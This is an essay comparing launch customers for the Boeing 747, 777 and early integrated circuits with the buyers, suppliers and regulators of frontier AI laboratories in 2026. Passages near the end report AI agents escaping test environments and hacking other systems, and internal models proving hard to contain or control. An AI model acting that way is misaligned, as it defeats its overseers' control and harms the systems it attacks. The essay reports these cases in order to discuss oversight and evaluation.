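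Early orders helped bring down the price of integrated circuits. EEJournal reports that the Apollo team paid Fairchild $43.50 per circuit in February 1962 and $29.10 in April, a fall of a third in two months. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Apollo's computer programme used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, a total of only $4 million to $6 million. The government as a whole spent $111 million on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1965. Apollo's main contribution may have been to show other buyers that the circuits worked.

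The chipmakers gave up little to get this business. Some of the Minuteman circuits were custom designs, but Apollo used a simple logic gate that civilian computers could also use, and Fairchild already sold it and could ship it from stock within days.

The government was much less successful when it tried to choose the technology itself. In the 1950s and early 1960s the Army spent $26 million on its own method of shrinking electronics, while the Navy supported another and the Air Force a third. Slomovic points out that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes, and that Kilby had no government funding when he invented it. The armed forces were right to want smaller electronics but mostly backed the wrong ways of making them. Similarly, Pan Am's Trippe was right to want more than 350 seats but wrong about the double-decker.

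The government also lost its influence over chipmakers once chips succeeded commercially. Military chips had to withstand a wider range of temperatures and more radiation than commercial ones, and the armed forces wanted to buy the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Manufacturers lost interest in these orders once they had a large civilian market. By 1979 the Defense Department had to start its own programme to get the advanced chips it needed. It was expected to cost about $200 million, but by 1988 the cost was approaching $1 billion.

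### The eight airlines behind the Boeing 777

Boeing took a different approach with the 777, a large twin-engined airliner, by consulting eight airlines on its design. In the late 1980s it had hoped to sell an enlarged version of its 767, but airlines were not interested. In January 1990 it brought together All Nippon Airways, American, British Airways, Cathay Pacific, Delta, Japan Airlines, Qantas and United, and gave them a 23-page questionnaire about what they wanted. By March the group had agreed on the outline of a new aircraft, with up to 325 seats and a cabin nearly as wide as the 747's.

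United was the launch customer for the Boeing 777. It ordered 34 in October 1990, with options on 34 more, and set demanding requirements, such as flying non-stop to Hawaii from Denver, where thin air makes take-off harder. But other airlines also changed the design. Boeing made the fuselage wider for Cathay Pacific and longer for All Nippon, and British Airways got more built-in test equipment and a more flexible cabin.

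Boeing could also make a feature optional if only some customers might want it. It offered folding wingtips so that the 777 could fit at gates meant for smaller aircraft, but no airline bought them. If a dominant buyer had insisted on the wingtips, every 777 might have carried the extra weight.

By June 1997, two years after the first passenger flight, 25 airlines had ordered 323 Boeing 777s. Boeing had delivered 1,798 by October 2026, more than any other wide-body airliner. The group of eight airlines was only one reason for this success. Regulators had also begun to let twin-engined aircraft fly long routes over oceans, and engines had become far more reliable. Boeing had decades more experience than in 1966, and enough money to start without collecting half the price in advance. A committee of eight airlines might never have agreed to anything as risky as the 747.

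### When a dominant early buyer helps

Good outcomes seem to depend on whether the first buyer's needs resemble those of later users, how soon others buy, and whether the maker can still change the design.

| Case | Were the early buyer's needs like later users'? | How soon did others buy? | Could the maker still change the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | Partly | Within three months | Yes, but at great cost |
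| Airbus A380 | No, for most airlines | Others ordered first, then largely stopped | Only with more buyers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes for many airlines, no for pilots | Immediately | Yes, but it corrected MCAS only after the crashes |
| Light-water reactor | Doubtful | After about ten years | Slowly, because plants run for decades |
| Integrated circuits | Yes | Most sales were civilian within five years | Yes, with each new circuit |
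| Boeing 777 | Yes, because eight airlines took part | Widely within a few years | Yes, during design |

The first condition probably matters most, but the MAX shows that "users" has to include people who do not sign the contract. Southwest's needs were much like those of other airlines with 737 fleets, but they differed from those of a pilot who had never heard of MCAS. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress that a manufacturer selling aircraft worldwide has to make sure that pilots worldwide can operate them.

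Early sales to other buyers can do harm as well as good. They helped integrated circuits and the 777 because the new customers brought money and their own demands. If Cowan is right about reactors, later buyers made matters worse because each copied the last and made the navy's choice harder to reverse. The effect depends on whether later buyers are free to ask for something different and whether the maker can afford to provide it.

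The third condition mainly affects how long a mistake lasts. A chip maker that misjudged its customers in 1965 could sell them a different circuit the next year, while a utility that chose the wrong reactor would run it for decades.

These conditions are only a reasonable guess, because the six cases were not randomly sampled. All are famous, and historians rarely write about first orders that led to an ordinary product at an ordinary profit. The conditions also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Even if each of the three conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in eight ways, so six cases cannot cover every combination.

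A fairer test would compare the largest customer's share of early orders with total sales for every airliner launched since the 1950s. It would still omit aircraft that manufacturers never built because no airline would place the first order.

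## Who could play Pan Am's part in frontier AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of frontier AI with the 747, or with launch customers in general. Making that comparison means looking for a buyer that commits early enough and spends enough to change what a laboratory builds.

Pan Am ordered the 747 first, paid half the price in advance, set requirements and flew the aircraft before any other airline. It also dealt directly with the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney. The Pan Am Historical Foundation describes conferences at which Pan Am, Boeing and Pratt & Whitney worked out how much the new engines could lift and how many people an airframe could hold.

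In frontier AI, different organisations do the jobs Pan Am did for the 747. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, is the closest equivalent to the aircraft's engines, and laboratories mostly rent it from cloud companies. Investors provide money in advance. Most customers pay only for what they use, after the model is finished. The first user is usually the laboratory itself.

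Anthropic has disclosed the most detailed figures, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, but its arrangements may not be typical. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's terms comes from Microsoft's accounts.

### Cloud companies that supply, invest and buy

Microsoft came closest to Pan Am's position in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI had no commercial product yet and could hardly have paid for so much computing itself.

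Most of the money now goes from OpenAI to Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion in costs on one OpenAI financial statement. OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent. Microsoft therefore looks more like Boeing in 1966 than Pan Am, because it is building expensive capacity largely for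 one customer.

Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in its own products, but its special position as a customer has weakened. It gave up exclusive access to the models in July 2026, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

Anthropic has similar ties to three cloud companies. The minimum spending below is from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the other terms are from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

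| Cloud company | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Agreement runs to | Shares bought under 2026 agreement | Further financing | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $10.0 billion | Up to $20 billion | Revenue targets and conditions in other compute contracts |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $5.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | Compute capacity milestones |
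| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Anthropic owes these minimums even if it uses less capacity than expected. It can end an agreement only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

All three companies own Anthropic shares and use its Claude models themselves or in their products. They also resell Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese article drawing on Reuters. The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could affect how much compute they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

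Amazon and Google could therefore do Anthropic considerable harm, but it is harder to show that they shape its models. Google's revenue targets reward Anthropic for building whatever sells, and Anthropic decides what that is. Amazon's milestones encourage Anthropic to use Amazon's computing capacity. Pan Am's agreement, by contrast, specified the plane's range, speed and weight. The AI contracts may contain more than the public can see. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic blacked out large parts of the published agreements, including the revenue targets.

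The cloud companies also cannot outvote Anthropic's management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a class of non-voting shares is held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. But Pan Am did not need votes at Boeing, because its contract required its approval for changes to the specification. Nothing public suggests that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has such a right over Claude.

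They could still hold back new money or capacity. Google, for example, can defer the financing that depends on revenue. But by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so it could probably manage without Google's $20 billion for some time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, but it is a small customer for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract was worth at most about 1.4 percent of its annualized revenue, which had reached $14 billion by February 2026, while Pan Am's order for the 747 was worth more than Boeing itself.

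Even so, government agencies provide some of the clearest evidence of a buyer changing a frontier model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. The company said it had built them in response to the agencies' feedback and that they refused less often to work with classified material. The agencies set requirements and Anthropic decided how to meet them, much as Pan Am and Boeing did in 1965. But Claude Gov was a special version for a few customers, and there is no sign that it changed the Claude everyone else uses.

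Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* (Particle News). This designation can keep a company's products out of defence work, including work by the Pentagon's contractors.

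Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

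Pan Am and Boeing argued about the aircraft's capabilities, while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about how the Pentagon could use Claude, a matter that airliner contracts mostly leave to the airline. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could stop buying and make Claude less attractive to its contractors. No public evidence shows that the dispute made Anthropic redesign Claude.

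According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Boeing could not quietly change how a 747 flew once Pan Am had accepted it, but a laboratory can update a model, or change what it refuses to do, while customers are relying on it. Whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a buyer that wants the product to stay as specified has some reason to worry about that.

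Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's business. By June its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, more than three times the February rate. The designation could still cost it much more than the contract was worth if defence contractors drop Claude, and Anthropic names its conflict with the administration as a risk to investors, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's influence came far more from its legal powers than from its orders, and a private customer could not do the same damage just by ceasing to buy.

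The government might gain another kind of influence as a shareholder. The blogger Prabhakar, citing a report by the news site NOTUS, writes that American officials held preliminary talks with large AI companies about buying stakes in them. Anthropic was not publicly part of those talks.

### Coding companies and other large customers

Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. Some investors guess that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, but nobody has confirmed this.

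Neither customer looks like a dominant early buyer. A customer with 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue is important, but Pan Am had ordered 25 of the first 53 Boeing 747s, or 47 percent. Anthropic also didn't depend on either customer to survive. Investors were already covering an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, and losing one of the two customers would have increased that loss by 7 percent at most.

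Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly since then. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, which averages about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. These figures don't show how much the largest few customers pay, so some of them may still be very important.

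Large customers also commit to very little spending in advance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. It has committed to pay its three main cloud suppliers more than 25 times that amount.

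Anthropic would like firmer commitments, and offers cheaper tokens to businesses that agree to spend a fixed minimum over several years. (Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and laboratories charge by the token.) Pan Am's commitment earned it the first places on the production line and a say in the design, while the customers Kahn describes are getting a discount.

A coding company that is unhappy with Anthropic can use other models instead of asking for changes. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both let programmers choose models from several laboratories, and each can also use a model of its own. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has introduced seven in-house models, and Prabhakar says one of them competes with Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Cursor has announced a model that it trained from scratch, with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).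 SpaceX, which already had an AI business, has bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The AI Daily Brief.

Unlike Pan Am, coding companies can switch to another supplier or build their own models, so laboratories have a strong reason to please them. But a customer that can leave so easily has less reason to spend years negotiating a specification, so the laboratory has to guess what would make the customer stay.

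Some customers have commissioned custom models. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 for Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal text. The project combined Harvey's knowledge of what lawyers needed with OpenAI's knowledge of how to train the model. This was close to Pan Am's exchange of knowledge with Boeing's engineers, although OpenAI had finished GPT-4 before the project began.

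Harvey's advantage did not last. In 2025 it reported that several newer general models outperformed its original system on its own test of legal work, and it also began offering models from Anthropic and Google. The features Pan Am requested stayed in the 747 for decades because Boeing kept building the same aircraft, but a custom model may be out of date in about a year, when a laboratory trains its next general model.

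### Laboratories as launch customers for chips and data centres

The comparison with Pan Am works best one step further up the supply chain, where laboratories are the buyers. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the buildings and equipment and can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay. Pan Am's order had much the same effect on Boeing's lenders.

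Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the lowest figure here. Kahn counts as much as $750 billion by including leased chips, and Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion. Not all of this is a firm promise. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027.

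The guaranteed minimum for the three cloud companies, $276.2 billion, is a safer number to compare with Pan Am's order. It is nearly eight times Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September, while Pan Am's $525 million order was about 0.6 times its 1966 revenue. Relative to revenue, Anthropic's commitment is more than twelve times as large as Pan Am's. The ratio exaggerates the risk, because Anthropic's payments run for up to a decade and its revenue has been growing much faster than any airline's. But if growth stops early, Anthropic will face the same kind of trouble Pan Am did in 1970, only much worse.

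Its suppliers will share that trouble. Pan Am's advance payments helped finance Boeing, but Broadcom, which supplies chips for Anthropic's use, is helping to finance its customer. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. In *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026), he puts Broadcom's leases with Anthropic at $161.2 billion in total. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could be left with unpaid notes and a large number of chips to lease to someone else.

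Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so somebody may still be paying for electricity long after the equipment it was meant for is gone.

Laboratories also appear to change the design of what they buy. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. In 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced that OpenAI would design its own chips and develop them with Broadcom. A laboratory knows which calculations its models perform most often and where delays in getting data slow them down, which a chip maker would struggle to learn without the laboratory's help. OpenAI has gone further than Pan Am usually did, because it is deciding how to meet its requirements as well as setting them.

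Chips may affect models in return, because laboratories prefer designs that run efficiently on the hardware they have. But Anthropic rents several kinds of chips from competing suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to shape Anthropic's models.

### Laboratories as their own first users

Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve customers at all. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to answer customers' requests. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be 27 percent. (He also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, more than Downing's total for everything. That figure may include other research costs, such as salaries.)

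Research includes training the models that customers will later use, so the split overstates how much Anthropic consumes for its own purposes. Still, its researchers are among the heaviest users of its models, which they use to write code and to help develop the next ones. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and safety, interprets the filing to mean that this is the core of the business plan. In his summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

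A laboratory in this position is an unusually good example of what von Hippel called a lead user. Its staff run into a model's faults before anyone else and gain a great deal from fixing them. They can also make the changes themselves, whereas Pan Am's specialists had to explain what they knew to Boeing's engineers. In a laboratory, the model's users and engineers work for the same company and are often the same people. They set the requirements, choose the solutions and decide whether the model is good enough.

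This efficiency has a drawback. Pan Am saved the 747's three-slot flaps by holding Boeing to a guarantee. A laboratory that misses an internal target can instead decide that the target was wrong. Its staff may disagree, sometimes fiercely, but they lack the separate interests and signed contract that made Pan Am hard to ignore.

The laboratory's needs may also differ from those of later users, as lead users' needs often do. A model that excels at running machine-learning experiments is valuable to its maker but may be no better at helping a nurse or a primary school teacher.

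Outside buyers would have even less influence if laboratories stopped selling their best models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

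OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic's second point is hard to dispute, because a model that writes code and runs experiments at a laboratory can do damage there, and fewer outsiders could notice.

If a laboratory kept its strongest models for internal use, it would be their only customer, as if Boeing had kept the 747 to carry its own staff and parts and gone on selling 707s to the airlines. Outside customers could still influence the weaker models on sale, but those models would matter less and less to what the laboratory did next.

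Money limits how long a laboratory could do this. If Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies were spread evenly over the life of the agreements, they would be about $35 billion a year. Its $131 billion would cover those payments for three to four years, before counting chip leases or salaries. Revenue from older models would extend that, at least until rivals released better ones. Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers give it a strong reason to keep releasing new models, although, as far as anyone knows, the suppliers have not asked for any particular one.

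### Do customers' payments already steer development?

One view is that customers must shape frontier AI, even without writing a specification. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the large AI companies, argued that OpenAI began with no discernible business model and developed one under pressure to profit from its products' popularity, pay for compute and satisfy a growing number of investors. A company under such pressure will focus on what brings in revenue. Anthropic faces further pressure from the targets in Google's financing and the payments it has promised its suppliers.

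Although coding is one of Claude's strongest areas and has brought in a great deal of money, customers probably didn't order the ability in advance. It seems more likely that the models became good at this work first, and that customers then paid for more of it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's products for getting work done with AI, surprised the company in 2026. If customers had done so, Anthropic should have been ready for the demand.

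The opposite view is that buyers have little to specify. A laboratory trains one large model on a wide range of text, and much of what the model can do comes from that general training. Further training sharpens some skills and changes the model's behaviour, but a bank, a hospital and a software company still get the same model, which each adapts with instructions and its own data. Harvey's experience fits this view, since general models improved and overtook the one OpenAI had trained for Harvey's needs.

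Laboratories do make choices, and this view goes too far if it implies otherwise. Claude Gov shows that they can change how readily a model refuses requests to suit a customer. They also decide which skills a model practises in the later stages of training, and commercial pressure can influence those decisions. Coding is hard to use as evidence either way, because laboratories have at least two reasons besides commercial pressure to work on it. They need models that program well for their own research, and coding is convenient to train because they can check a program by running it.

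A better test would use a skill that customers pay for but laboratories have little use for themselves, such as reading insurance claims. If models improved fastest at the tasks that brought in the most money, even after allowing for how easy those tasks are to check, that would be good evidence that customers were steering development. The test would need figures for revenue by type of task, which laboratories mostly keep private.

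## How regulators limited the 747, and what limits AI models

Boeing and Pan Am could settle most questions about the 747 between themselves, but the FAA decided whether it was safe enough to carry paying passengers. The FAA had no financial stake in the aircraft and gained nothing from an early delivery. Several organisations now have some of the same powers over frontier AI, but none has all of them.

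### What the FAA required of the 747

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show that its design meets a published set of rules. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. A20WE* (2016) lists the rules for the 747: the airliner standards of February 1965, some later amendments, and special conditions, which the FAA writes for features its ordinary rules do not cover.

One of the later amendments concerned evacuation. From March 1965, airlines had to show that their crews could empty a new type of aircraft through half its exits in 120 seconds. Manufacturers had no such test of their own until 24 October 1967, when they had to empty the aircraft in 90 seconds, according to FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004). Pan Am had signed its contract eighteen months earlier, so Boeing had to pass a test that did not exist when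 it made its promises. (The 90-second limit was not yet law when Joe Sutter rejected the double-decker either, though he may have expected it.)

Boeing held its first full-scale trial on 8 February 1969, the day before the 747's first flight. Blake and Borger recall that church volunteers played the passengers in a cabin mock-up, with Pan Am flight attendants as the crew. The first attempt took about two and a half minutes, and several people were hurt.

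The evacuation trials involved about 560 volunteers. If they could use only five of the ten main doors, 112 people had to leave through each door in 90 seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds, including the time to open the door and inflate the slide. In the first attempt, they managed one every 1.3 seconds. More people were injured before Boeing eventually met the 90-second limit, and Borger says the aircraft "just barely passed".

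The evacuation test was strict but artificial. The FAA explains that the test shows what an aircraft can do under one consistent set of conditions, and cannot prove that everyone would escape in every emergency. The test is also risky. In 19 such trials between 1972 and 1991, 269 of the 5,797 participants were injured, and in 1991 one of them was left paralysed.

Evacuation rules also limited Trippe's lounge. Pan Am had persuaded Boeing to give the space to passengers, but the FAA decided how many people could use it and what Boeing had to install. With one exit upstairs, the 747 could carry only eight passengers there, or 16 with a better slide and a smoke barrier. To carry more than 24, Boeing had to meet special conditions that the FAA wrote in the 1970s. The limit reached 110 only in the 1980s, on versions with a longer upper deck and a pair of full-size doors.

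### Ten months of tests

Boeing used five aircraft for the flight tests. Three belonged to Pan Am and one to TWA, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The 747 Testing Program*. Water barrels simulated the weight of passengers and freight. *747 Flight Test Certification*, a 1970 engineering paper, reports a total of 1,443 flight hours in ten and two-thirds months.

The most serious problem in the air was flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a wing apart. Boeing found it while testing which speeds were safe for the wing, and took most of a month to fix it. Part of the fix was adding depleted uranium counterweights to the outer engine housings.

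Boeing loaded two airframes on the ground until they broke. Blake watched the fuselage buckle beside the fifth door at 107 percent of the design load. He dates this to 5 January 1970, several days after the FAA approved the aircraft. Boeing may have already demonstrated the required strength and been looking for the breaking point, or his date may be wrong.

The FAA also issued a provisional certificate, which allowed Pan Am to train crews at Roswell, New Mexico, before the tests were complete, but not yet to sell tickets. Boeing made the last certification flight on 23 December, and the FAA dates full approval to 30 December. The date usually given, 31 December, is probably that of the ceremony.

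Certification therefore delayed the 747 by some weeks and added a weight penalty, but it did not cause the main delay. In September 1969, Pan Am's newsletter attributed that delay to the engines' thrust and fuel consumption, which it called "airline economic factors rather than anything else", as quoted by the Pan Am Historical Foundation. Pan Am was about to sell tickets and had a strong motive to say this, but the engine shortage at Everett supports its account.

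### The engine review of October 1970

The FAA had certified the JT9D engine in May 1969, but certification did not reveal how badly the engine would perform in service. On 17 August 1970, an Air France 747 lost an engine after leaving Montreal. On 18 September, an American Airlines 747 leased from Pan Am took off from San Francisco with 132 people on board.

NTSB's *Aircraft Incident Report* (1971) describes an engine failure sixteen seconds after lift-off. The rim of a turbine disk broke away and burst through the side of the engine. Fragments cut the fuel, hydraulic and electrical lines and punctured two panels under a fuel tank. A fire burned for about three minutes, and the extinguishers did little to stop it. The leaking fuel did not ignite, the crew landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

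The failure had begun days earlier in the first row of turbine blades. Their metal normally reached about 1,970°F at take-off and could safely reach no more than 2,025 to 2,050°F. Laboratory tests showed that the broken blades had spent several hours above 2,050°F. Broken blades shook the fixed vanes behind them until the vanes cracked too, and a loose part then wore through the disk. Engine readings from the week before the failure showed the trend, but American's computer analysis of them arrived five days too late.

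The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but only the FAA can order them. On 25 September, among other proposals, the NTSB asked the FAA to consider requiring airlines to use water injection at every take-off until Pratt & Whitney could supply better blades. The water would keep the existing blades cooler. The NTSB admitted that this would be expensive, since many aircraft lacked the equipment. The FAA later declined, partly because blades had also cracked in engines that used water.

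According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, some NTSB staff suggested grounding the fleet when they met with the FAA in early October. The FAA resisted, and the two agreed on inspections instead. The NTSB's published report doesn't mention the suggestion, so it was probably never the board's formal position. The report does record an agreement, dated 2 October, to inspect engines every 100 hours once they had run for more than 500 hours or 250 flights. Mechanics would use a borescope, an optical tube, to look inside the engines and find cracked blades before they broke.

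The inspections were a heavy burden, though much lighter than a grounding. The aircraft in the San Francisco incident had flown about eight hours a day since Pan Am received it. At that rate, each of its four engines would need an inspection every 12 or 13 days. *Engine Problems Almost Grounded Early 747s* (Thomas, 2023) reports that Air Canada was checking the first row of blades every 100 hours and the second row every 200.

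The inspections seem to have worked. No 747 had a fatal crash until November 1974, and an engine failure did not cause that one. But the FAA was lucky that the fuel at San Francisco did not catch fire, so the good outcome does not prove that the agency judged the risk correctly.

The FAA had the power to ground the 747. It used that power in 1979 on another wide-body, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people. It withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded all 138 of the aircraft at eight US airlines for 37 days. But the FAA opposed the grounding at first, and a passengers' association went to court to demand one, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

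Older complaints about the agency suggest that a regulator with the power to stop an aircraft may still be slow to use it. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls the FAA's handling of the aircraft's cargo door "timid". A door blew off during certification tests in 1970 and the FAA ordered a correction, but another door later burst open in flight.

### The White House and the Civil Aeronautics Board

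Trippe had also sought political approval in the spring of 1966, from President Johnson and then from Robert McNamara, although no law seems to have required him to. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, McNamara worried that the 747 would add to the inflation already expected from the Air Force's $2 billion C-5A programme.

He also had a possible conflict of interest in judging whether the C-5A could serve as an airliner. His department was buying the plane and might have paid less for each one if airlines had bought a civilian version. There is no sign that this influenced him, and he let the 747 go ahead. But for a few days the Pentagon had a say over an airliner that competed, at least in theory, with an aircraft it was paying for. Trippe had no published standard to meet and probably could not have appealed a refusal.

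The Civil Aeronautics Board had formal powers over the airline but not the aircraft. From 1938 until deregulation, an American airline needed the board's permission to fly a route, and the president had the final say on international routes. The board also controlled domestic fares, while airlines negotiated most international fares among themselves, subject to governments' approval.

The board helped to decide whether a large aircraft would be profitable, although it had no say in the design of a wing or an engine. It kept Pan Am out of the domestic market. Pan Am also could not cut its fares until the seats were full, as a company with a bigger and cheaper product normally would. Its influence on Boeing did not help it with these limits on routes and fares.

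### What can stop an AI model in late 2026

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under the EU's AI Act, the largest fine is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine this year could reach about $140 million, far less than it would lose if it were shut out of the European market.

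The Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and report serious incidents. They do not need a certificate to release it. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can demand access to the model, appoint outside experts to examine it, and require the maker to restrict or withdraw it.

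The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these cases, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission has little power over a model while only its maker is using it, whereas Pan Am needed provisional approval even to train its pilots on the 747.

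The United States has weaker written rules, but its government has already stopped a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the system. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement.

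On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That is hard to dispute, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat the framework as optional.

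The third check comes from evaluators invited in by the laboratories. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

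OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates their power, because an examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. They are more like the NTSB's investigators in 1970, who could find out what had gone wrong and publish it but had to persuade others to act. The NTSB was still in a stronger position, because the law gave it access and Boeing could not remove passages from its reports.

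### Four ways to compare them

| | Fixed test | Independent judge | Power to stop release | Regulator separate from customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and the 747 | Yes, with special conditions | Yes, but relying on Boeing's tests | Yes, before and after | Mostly |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | Yes, but no approval needed beforehand | Mostly |
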